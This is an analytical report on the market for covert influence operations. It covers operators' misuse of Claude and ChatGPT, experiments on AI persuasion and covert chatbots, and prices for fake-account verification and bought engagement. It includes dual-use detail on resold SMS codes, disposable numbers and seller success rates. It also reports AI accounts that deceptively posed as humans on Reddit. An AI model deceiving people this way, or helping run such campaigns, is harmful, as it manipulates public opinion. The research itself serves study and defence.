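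States mostly save staff time. Anthropic found that people working for three Iranian propaganda institutions had used Claude to write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and target databases. It judged that this work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office, which Iran could have provided. A state can also buy the technology instead of a finished campaign. Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the US military was interested in acquiring AI to run propaganda campaigns overseas.

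People with little money get the largest increase in output, and that increase doesn't depend on what any firm charges. One person ran the fake-news operation in Bangladesh, rotating among 29 Claude accounts and using a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. At Doctor Zhivago's price for a short article, the stories alone would have cost $4,500, although a local writer would probably have charged much less.

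A new buyer can get text from a language model for little or no money, then pay to have it amplified. *2 tys. złotych i setki tysięcy wyświetleń. Tak się manipuluje Polakami*, an article in the Polish outlet Interia Biznes that cites a NATO report, puts the cost of a disinformation campaign at only 2,000 zloty, or a little over $500.

A price cut of 20%, from $100,000 to $80,000, would not help this buyer, who could not afford either price. It would help a campaign with $85,000 to spend. Lower prices are therefore likely to bring firms new clients from among organizations that could almost afford the old price, while individuals with very little money are more likely to work alone.

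Producing more content does not necessarily bring more readers. A buyer with an audience but too few staff may gain more readers from a model than a buyer who starts with no audience and no staff. For example, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to write articles that appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. Even in this case, one post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

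### One operator and 300 accounts

In 2026 Anthropic banned an account used by a single operator, whom it linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operator ran Claude as a persona called "Deadshot" and loaded the same instructions into hundreds of sessions. The instructions described a campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an international Islamist movement.

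The operator worked on five projects at once. One was a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, and another was a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss group and published human rights reports written for the state. The operator also wrote UN Human Rights Council testimony for two people, neither of whom was to mention the UAE. The other two projects were profiles of journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament, and dossiers on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

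Before language models, this work would have required a small agency with researchers, writers and a manager to keep the projects consistent. Six people at a hypothetical salary of $8,000 a month would cost $48,000 a month, which the UAE could easily have paid, so the state gains little financially. Secrecy may matter more, because five fewer people know about the operation. But the operator replaced those people with a service whose provider could investigate the sessions, and the instructions named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work.

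AI did not remove the cost of distribution, because the operator funded the social media network that amplified the material. The operation also needed two people willing to deliver the testimony. Anthropic's summary of trends refers to ghostwritten testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of this case Anthropic says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation as Category Three because the activity ran across several platforms.

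Anthropic does not specify whether the operator was an official, an employee or a contractor, so the government may have done without a firm or may have hired one with a much smaller staff. The case is good evidence that a model can replace much of an agency's desk work, but not that clients no longer need outside help.

### What clients still pay for

Clients can pay a firm to keep their names out of a campaign. Anthropic traced the Deadshot operation to UAE officials but could not identify the customers of LKM, the French agency with 70 fake news sites. Two cases are too few to show that firms hide their clients better, but Anthropic cites deniability as a reason to hire such firms.

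Firms also sell access to people with followers. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) identified more than 80 influencers on X who were likely paid to promote articles favorable to the AI industry. The campaigns appear to have gone through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. A client could write the articles with a model, but would still need to find 80 influencers and negotiate with each of them.

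A model can sometimes make contacts at news outlets unnecessary. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under the names of fake journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). At Doctor Zhivago's asking price of $1,340 for a middling site, 100 placements would have cost more than $130,000. Placements in these outlets may have been worth less, but a client who can persuade editors by email has less reason to pay for a firm's contacts.

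Local knowledge is harder to replace. In October 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation behind a supposed research center in Latin America, whose employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to create campaign content. They may have used another company's model, but they still employed local people.

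An established firm can also start work immediately with accounts it already has. A new buyer would first need to make its fake accounts behave normally for a period, as the Turkish company BBS Bilisim did before using its own. AI agents may weaken this advantage. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of agents to open fake accounts and post from them with little human help, though the campaigns were crude. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, published three weeks later, found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

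### Selling activity instead of persuasion

A client can't easily see whether a campaign has changed anyone's mind, so firms sell things they can count, such as posts. Suppose the port operator's firm has $16,000 left over. It could buy 200,000 posts, or spend two months winning over a respected dockworker whose support would change the minds of 300 residents. In its report to the client, the firm would list either 200,000 posts or one new supporter. A firm that wants to renew the contract therefore has a reason to buy the posts, even if they persuade nobody.

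Cheaper text makes this problem worse because firms can raise the numbers they report for less money. A model can write more posts, and it can add comments by having a firm's accounts answer each other. It doesn't bring in real viewers, but dashboards such as BBS Bilisim's also let users order artificial views. The incentive does not depend on AI, since the Social Design Agency was already claiming credit for election results and millions of comments.

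Models also make it easier to write reports on a campaign. The Russian operators behind the Latin American research center used ChatGPT mainly to report to an unknown superior. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also has a section on internal reporting in the Iranian operation. We can't tell from this how accurate the reports were, but a model can describe a failed campaign as fluently as a successful one.

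Some claims of success are hard to check even when the seller is sincere. Black Iceberg, an American company, asked adult content creators with North Korean soldiers among their subscribers to do things like open a refrigerator on camera. Nextgov/FCW's *Inside America’s next information war* reports that a captured North Korean soldier later told Ukrainian media he wanted to visit a grocery store, and that several creators recognized his voice. The article calls the effort a success, but nobody knows whether he would have said the same thing without seeing the videos.

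Fear of influence operations can also increase demand for them. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, said on the Lawfare podcast that there are multiple Russian contractors because of a "collective fear of influence operations". If clients buy campaigns because they believe their rivals' campaigns work, a seller can win business without showing that its own campaigns work.

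### Do clients punish failure?

Sellers who deliver nothing should eventually lose their clients, and political clients find out on election day whether they have won. Some buyers know the market well, as Cambridge Analytica did when it turned down Tal Hanan's price for Kenya. A firm that depends on repeat business or recommendations has a reason to protect its reputation, even if its clients can't measure persuasion.

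Clients can also check some results without relying on the seller. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University described one method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They studied 11 false stories that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 had spread about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Each story contained a word, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", that people had rarely used in posts about him. By counting posts that contained both his name and that word, they estimated that an average of 8% of the conversation about him on X in the following week concerned the planted story.

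Linvill argues that the campaign was trying to change what people talk about, because this can be as powerful as changing what they think. A client with that aim could use the same method to judge a seller. But simple counts would also include posts by the seller's own accounts and by people debunking the story, so the client would have to read a sample. The method also works poorly for a campaign that praises a minister in ordinary words.

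Commercial clients may be better than political ones at holding sellers to account. The Kenyan marketer who used Claude for political tweets also promoted retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. A brand can count the clicks and sales from a link, but a politician has no similar way to count the votes a post wins.

Election results are a much weaker test than they seem. Suppose a campaign raises a candidate's vote by half a percentage point, while other events typically move the result five points away from the forecast. For the average gain to be twice its standard error, the client would need to observe

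$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 5}{0.5}\right)^2 = 400$$

elections. If the campaign raised the vote by five points, four would be enough. Elections can therefore expose a seller who promises a landslide, but not one who charges too much for a tiny effect.

Luck can also give ineffective firms a good record. If 64 firms with no effect each worked on three evenly matched races, about eight would have backed the winner every time and could show that record to the next client. A large client could test a firm by running a campaign in some districts but not in similar ones, but few candidates would give up votes to find out whether a firm is effective.

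There seems to be no public data on how often clients return, or whether sellers lose business after their candidates lose. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they influence public opinion. A client who sees only the seller's dashboard will find this even harder to judge than researchers do.

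### Prices and new sellers in 2025 and 2026

There is very little direct evidence that prices have fallen. No public series tracks what the same influence campaign cost before and after firms began using language models. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, C. Shawn Eib of the disinformation detection company Alethea claimed that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer these services. His opinion is informed, but the article includes no prices or count of firms.

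Doublespeed is the clearest example of a new seller. The American startup offers clients control of thousands of social media accounts with AI-generated content, according to 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media*. Humans do about 5% of the work, adding final touches. Futurism's *Spam as Service* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested $1 million and that a founder, Zuhair Lakhani, called Anthropic's Claude Code "our third cofounder". But a coding tool can't supply the farm of about 1,100 phones that Doublespeed uses to run its accounts.

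Doublespeed charges $1,500 to $7,500 a month. The top plan allows up to 3,000 posts, according to Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale*, so a client who uses all of them pays $2.50 per post. Doctor Zhivago asked $8 for a post in 2019. We can't treat the difference as a fall in price, because Doublespeed sells mainly to marketers, while Doctor Zhivago sold covert campaigns one task at a time. Doublespeed also advertises its results in views. Lakhani claimed that one client got 4.7 million views in less than a month from 15 fake accounts, but didn't show how many of those viewers bought or believed anything.

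The skills may also be spreading. Anthropic found one actor building a course on how to run an influence operation with AI. If the course attracted students, some might become sellers, and others might run their own operations instead of hiring a seller. Either result would fit the forecast by Goldstein and colleagues.

Cheap AI content has not ended the demand for human creators. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) identified more than 100 creators whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living in the US. The top rate is 12 times Doublespeed's lowest price per post. The group paid one man to play a struggling young Texan called Drew, although it could have created the character with AI for much less. One of the Drew videos got nearly 3 million views.

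## Does AI-written material persuade people better?

A video with 3 million views is worth little to a political client if the viewers don't believe it, or have forgotten it by election day. A campaign's effect on opinion depends on how many people it reaches, how much it changes the average person's mind and how long the change lasts. For a client who needs support on a particular day,

$$E = N \times d \times k$$

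where *N* is reach, *d* is the average change in opinion just after people see the material, and *k* is the fraction of that change that remains on the day.

Suppose the port operator's 600 posts reach 2,000 residents and raise support for the terminal among them by one percentage point. If half of that change remains when the council votes, the campaign has gained 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 10 supporters. With a language model, the firm could publish 6,000 posts, but it may still gain only 10 supporters if the posts come from the same 60 accounts and reach the same 2,000 residents. The table compares this with other invented results.

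| Change to the campaign | Reach (*N*) | Change in support (*d*) | Fraction remaining (*k*) | Supporters gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1 point | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ten times as many posts | 2,000 | 1 point | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ten times as many posts, and repetition helps | 2,000 | 1.3 points | 0.5 | 13 |
| More persuasive posts | 2,000 | 1.5 points | 0.5 | 15 |
| Ten times as many readers | 20,000 | 1 point | 0.5 | 100 |

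Repetition might help persuade people because they tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that campaigns already exploit this effect by posting one message from many accounts. A model can word the message differently each time, so readers might mistake the posts for the independent opinions of many people.

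Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only *d*. In some, researchers return to the same people later, which gives an estimate of *k*. Very few experiments provide any evidence about *N*, because the researchers pay people to read or talk.

### Articles

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of GPT-3's writing with real propaganda. The researchers took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably came from Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each of the same topics. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. For comparison, each also gave an opinion on the other four topics without reading about them.

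Only 24.4% of people agreed with a claim they had not read about. Agreement rose to 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda and to 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. Without the two GPT-3 articles that did not make the intended claim, agreement among GPT-3's readers was 45.6%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the figure for the original propaganda.

With better prompts and only the best of the three articles on each topic, GPT-3 reached 52.7%. That figure overstates the model's advantage, because the researchers used the survey's own results to choose the best articles, and the human propagandists did not get three attempts. Both GPT-3 and the propagandists had large effects, perhaps because few Americans had a settled opinion on topics such as whether Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border.

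DCWeekly, a fake American news site in a Russian campaign, provides rarer evidence, because its operators began using AI on a date that outsiders can identify. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles before and after that date. Most of the articles were filler that made the site look real, so that its operators could plant invented stories there. One story claimed that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated it.

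Until September 20, 2023, the site copied its filler almost word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After that, the articles had new wording but kept the facts, quotations and pictures of their sources. One article from the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had written it. Others contained leftover notes about the slant the operators wanted, such as cynicism about NATO. The operators also had a model score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

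The researchers downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before the BBC exposed it that December, and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November. The operators had slowed down in the two months before they adopted AI. Using those two months as the baseline would have exaggerated the increase, so the researchers compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
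|---|---|---|
| Articles a day, relative to the busier period before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average mix of topics in an article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The last four rows compare June with October. A classifier scored each article from 0 to 1 on how well a description such as "The text mentions guns" fitted it. Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, less than three weeks after the switch, so some of the change reflects the news. But the scores for guns and crime rose even when the researchers controlled for articles about Israel and Ukraine.

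To measure the mix of topics, the researchers used software that sorted the words of each article into 28 topics. If $p_i$ is the fraction of the article that belongs to topic *i*, its score is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero for an article about a single topic and 0.69 for one split evenly between two, using natural logarithms. Wack and colleagues interpret the increase as a wider range of coverage. However, they averaged the scores of individual articles, so the result shows how many topics a typical article combines. A site could cover all 28 topics and still score zero if every article stuck to one.

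The change in sources is better evidence that coverage widened. Before adopting AI, DCWeekly needed articles that already had the right slant. Afterwards, it could use a model to add the slant to an ordinary Fox News story or translate Russian state media into English. This wider choice of sources may also explain why the site published more, since copying articles already took almost no effort. But Wack and colleagues acknowledge that the operators may have hired staff or received more money at the same time. There was also no similar site without AI to compare it with.

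The researchers tested persuasion on 880 American adults, using ten randomly chosen articles from each period about the war in Ukraine. Reading an article from either period made people considerably more likely to agree with its main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers also found the website equally credible in both periods.

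DCWeekly therefore published more articles, but they were about as persuasive as the old ones, so *d* is unchanged. The test covered only one subject, so it would have missed any advantage from writing about guns and crime instead. Wack and colleagues counted articles, not visitors, so we don't know whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in more readers.

### Conversations

A model can answer a person's objections in conversation, but at first this didn't make models more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 people to chat with a Claude model, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. Both the model and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower college tuition, and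 both raised support by about 13 percentage points. A little over half of each effect remained after five weeks.

A second experiment with 5,267 people compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, on three issues. The model was no more persuasive than the advertisements, and on one of the two measures it was slightly less so. By March 2026 models had improved. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that seven leading models together outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

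Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes a study in *Nature* in which American voters talked with a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 election. A chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020. The effect was weaker a month later, and the chatbots seldom changed voting plans, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

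The best test of AI against skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed British policy issues and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The table gives the average change in agreement relative to a comparison group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

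| Persuader | Preparation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
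| AI limited to human speed and length | — | About 10 |
| AI without limits | — | About 13 |

The effects are measured in points on a scale of agreement, so an effect of 10 does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI won mostly by saying more. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and length to a debater's, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the coached debaters. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment on conspiracy beliefs, an AI became much less persuasive when its instructions ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. Roughly halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken the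 effect, so a model doesn't need to write as much as it can to be persuasive.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were almost unable to tell when their partner was making things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each talked to a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.

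The AI's success in pushing people toward the theory is less useful to a propagandist than it sounds, because a later correction reversed the false belief. In mock social media posts, participants whom the AI had pushed toward the theory did little to promote it, while debunking had a large effect on what people wrote. A campaign's first converts may therefore not recruit many others.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether people would give up money. In the fourth experiment, each person could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Relative to the comparison group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

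The effects on opinions faded too. After five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, so *k* was about 0.14. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the true effect could be zero. An influence firm working on an election ten months away would do better to wait until closer to the vote, or would have to repeat the conversations.

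### From a paid conversation to a feed

Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants about £12 an hour, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Facebook users aren't paid to read a post or answer a fake account. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most research on AI persuasion enforces exposure in this way. David Rand, who worked on the *Nature* study, has made a similar point about his own results, calling engagement a high bar (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

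Few people may be willing to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news feature, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so. If an AI moved each of those 73 by 13 points, the average change across all 8,000 would be 0.12 points. Volunteers may also be easier to persuade than the people who refused.

Posts in a feed also lack what made the AI persuasive. A 40-token post has room for one or two claims rather than 37, and the reader may scroll past before finishing it. The author can't find out what the reader objects to, and other people can reply that the post is nonsense. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content in general varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so writing a slightly better post than a human could adds little.

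The best evidence from outside a single survey session suggests that covert persuasion by chatbots has little effect on political views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

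Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. The difference doesn't prove that people resist hidden persuasion, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject and may have had few chances to argue. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The lesson for an influence firm is much the same either way, because it too has to wait for somebody to take an interest.

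Once a conversation starts, a model's persuasiveness does not seem to depend on whether it claims to be a human or an AI. The two claims worked equally well in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues. Seeing the chatbot's instructions might help people resist it, but a covert operator would never show them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people read the chatbot's exact instructions before talking to it, and its estimated effect fell on all 60 issues.

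### Fake accounts that hold long conversations

The laboratory results would apply better to a fake account that befriends someone and talks with them privately for days. The account could bring up politics after it gains the person's trust, so it wouldn't need a target who wants to debate a machine. It could also return to the subject before the effect faded. We don't know whether friendship would make the arguments more persuasive, because the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were strangers to their partners.

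An account posing as a new human friend will look suspicious if it answers with 294 words in under a second. If the operator slows the model down and shortens its replies, the account loses about a quarter of its persuasive effect. It would still persuade people about as well as a coached debating champion, and twice as well as an ordinary member of the public.

Using models could reduce labor costs by much more than it increases persuasion. A 14-minute conversation costs £7 at the debaters' basic wage and between 33 and 65 cents at Cyber Front Z's. *Tailored Truths* priced a similar debate with a model at less than half a cent. A state could hire thousands of people to chat but not thousands of debating champions, so for long conversations, models may offer even a rich client something it could not buy before.

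Unidentified researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts that debated users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyzes the tactics in the comments, including how the accounts presented their identities and claimed authority. A firm couldn't count on finding people so willing to debate elsewhere. US election campaigns are also experimenting with AI text conversations, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

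Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI persuasion worked as well outside experiments as in them, we should see the effects by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Tadepalli finds no evidence of effects on that scale. The argument is reasonable for mass campaigns, whose results should show up in polls or on platforms, but weaker for private conversations, which outsiders rarely see.

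### Which products gain most?

Social media posts probably gain the least in persuasion, because a reader spends only a few seconds on each one. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which policy messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, whether the label credited an AI or a human expert. This should reassure a firm worried about readers recognizing AI text, but it gives no reason to expect AI posts to persuade better than human ones.

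AI increases the number of articles an operation can publish more than it increases their persuasiveness. DCWeekly's articles were no more persuasive after the site adopted AI, but its operators could publish more of them and draw on a wider range of sources. An agency that writes badly in its audience's language has more to gain.

Tailored messages are the product most likely to disappoint a client. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested generic AI messages, AI messages customized for the reader, and interactive conversations with an AI. All three changed attitudes, but the customized messages and the conversations had little more effect than a single generic message. A firm that charges extra for psychological profiles, as GoLaxy's leaked files suggest it hoped to, may be selling something that adds little persuasive effect. Profiles could still help a firm decide whom to contact.

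The evidence on conversations is more mixed. Marketplace's *Can an AI chatbot change your political beliefs?* (2025) reports that in a study of 77,000 people, some chatbots were 40% to 50% more persuasive than a static message after about nine minutes of conversation. Differences in the models and instructions may explain why Argyle and colleagues found a smaller advantage. Even if the 40% to 50% figure is right, chatbots would have to talk with about 70% as many people as read a static message to have the same total effect. Talking with the 73 people who would discuss politics with an AI would then have about the same effect as showing a static message to 106 people, and it's usually easier to find 106 readers.

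Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They also concluded that a campaign could expand traditional methods much more easily, so a client with a large budget might run out of people willing to talk to a chatbot before spending it all.

Conversations are therefore most useful when a client wants to persuade a few particular people. If the port operator's firm drew 50 residents into long private conversations, and each conversation moved a resident by 10 points, the total effect would equal five residents going from complete opposition to complete support. If that effect faded as fast as the effect of the posts, the equivalent of two or three residents would remain by the council vote, compared with 10 from the original 600 posts. But if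 the vote depended on one wavering councillor, a fake constituent who could answer every objection might be more effective than all the posts.

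## Do fake accounts and purchased engagement limit what a firm can do?

A fake constituent can keep answering a councillor's objections only until the platform removes the account. The port operator's firm needs 60 accounts, and the three hypothetical budgets include no savings from AI on accounts. Accounts could therefore limit a firm even after its writing becomes almost free, but only if they are expensive to get or hard to keep.

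### Phone numbers and resold codes

Email addresses are free, so anyone could open thousands of accounts on a platform that required only an email address. Most platforms therefore also require SMS verification. Few people have more than one or two phone numbers, and getting another usually takes money and sometimes photo ID. In principle, an operator who wants a thousand accounts has to pay for a thousand numbers.

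But the one-time code shows only that somebody can read messages sent to a number, and that person may not be the one who will use the account. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers and charge customers for each code they pass on. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this trade a cornerstone of online manipulation.

Anton Dek explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that a seller can also use a single SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the card's cost from codes for popular apps such as Facebook and profit from codes for the other platforms.

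Several accounts on the same platform can share a phone number too. *Identity Amortization* (2026) calculates what this saves, using old prices that Thomas and colleagues published for Google accounts. A resold code cost 14 cents and verified one account. A SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents, or 3 to 8 cents per account if it verified five. Estimating an operator's costs from the price of a code may therefore give too high a figure.

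Some phone numbers are free to use. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) examined disposable numbers, whose incoming messages appear on public websites, and found that nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code. Messages for creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in 2018 to millions. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were still sending codes to these numbers.

### The price of a verification

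Dek and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records the daily price of SMS verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. They identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects each seller's price and the number of verifications it has in stock. The average price is

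$$\bar{P} = \frac{\sum_j n_j p_j}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where *p*ⱼ is the price of an offer and *n*ⱼ is the stock at that price. For example, if one seller lists 900,000 verifications at 5 cents and another lists 100,000 at 50 cents, the average is 9.5 cents.

The index gives more weight to the most plentiful offers, which may not be the best ones. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded only 21% of the time with one large seller but more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms can now recognize and block. If the 5-cent codes worked 21% of the time and the seller gave no refunds, each verified account would cost about 24 cents.

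The next table gives average prices from July 2024 to July 2025 and what the port operator's firm would pay for 60 codes.

| Country of the phone number | Average price | 60 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $296 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $194 |
| United States | $0.26 | $16 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $6 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $5 |

Verification codes for Japanese and Australian phone numbers are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers must show photo ID. But 60 Japanese codes still cost less than a quarter of what the seller Doctor Zhivago asked for placing one article on a middling site. A firm can usually use numbers from a cheaper country, because few Facebook users can tell which country's number was used to open an account.

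WhatsApp and Telegram differ from the other platforms because they tie each account to a visible phone number, so a supposed resident of Osaka with a Russian number would look odd. Verifying an account costs a worldwide average of $1.02 on WhatsApp and $0.89 on Telegram, compared with 8 to 11 cents on Meta, X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. X recently began showing where accounts come from, which could make local accounts more valuable there too, though many sellers offer ways around these labels.

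### Price rises before elections

Dek and colleagues also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. On Facebook and Instagram, they found no link between prices and elections.

The researchers think influence operations were probably buying local accounts. That would explain why prices rose on the two apps that display phone numbers, where an operator can't just use accounts from the cheapest country. But scammers may also buy accounts before an election, and sellers may raise prices because they expect political customers, whether or not any arrive.

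A fall in supply would also raise prices. If WhatsApp blocks more suspicious numbers before an election, sellers have fewer usable ones to offer. To distinguish this from higher demand, researchers would need to know how many verifications people bought, because sales rise when demand grows and fall when supply shrinks. The index instead records the stock that sellers list, which can fall in both cases.

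That account prices didn't rise on Facebook and Instagram is weak evidence that influence firms were inactive there, because they could have bought accounts from any country or used ones they already had. Dek adds that state operators often have their own closed infrastructure, so their activity is hard to see in market prices.

The increases are also too small to stop anybody. At the average WhatsApp price, a 15% rise adds about $150 to the cost of 1,000 accounts.

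### An experiment with ten sellers

Between September and November 2025, researchers working for NATO StratCom COE bought fake engagement on seven platforms and tracked how much of it remained (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). They opened 28 accounts, published 126 non-political posts from them, and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. The sellers delivered 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and the researchers identified 30,011 fake accounts behind the engagement.

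The team checked the accounts five weeks after the purchase and monitored the engagement for four weeks.

| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts removed | Engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
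| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The average removal rate across platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024 and by far the highest since the tests began. Every platform has equal weight in this average, so it does not mean that half of the 30,011 accounts were removed. VKontakte's very high rate and the addition of Bluesky raised the average, but it would still be 40% without them.

Platforms do not always remove a fake account's engagement when they remove the account. VKontakte deleted nearly all of the fake accounts but left 70% of the engagement in place, and Bluesky left all of it. A firm could still show those likes to its client. But sellers delivered the engagement more slowly, with about 76.5% arriving within 72 hours, compared with 96% in 2024. A client who wants a post to look popular on its first day may not care about likes that arrive a week later.

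The experiment's summary gives a lower figure for X, "approximately half" of fake accounts and interactions. For accounts, 82% is more likely to be right, because the seven removal rates average 50.4% only if X's is 82%.

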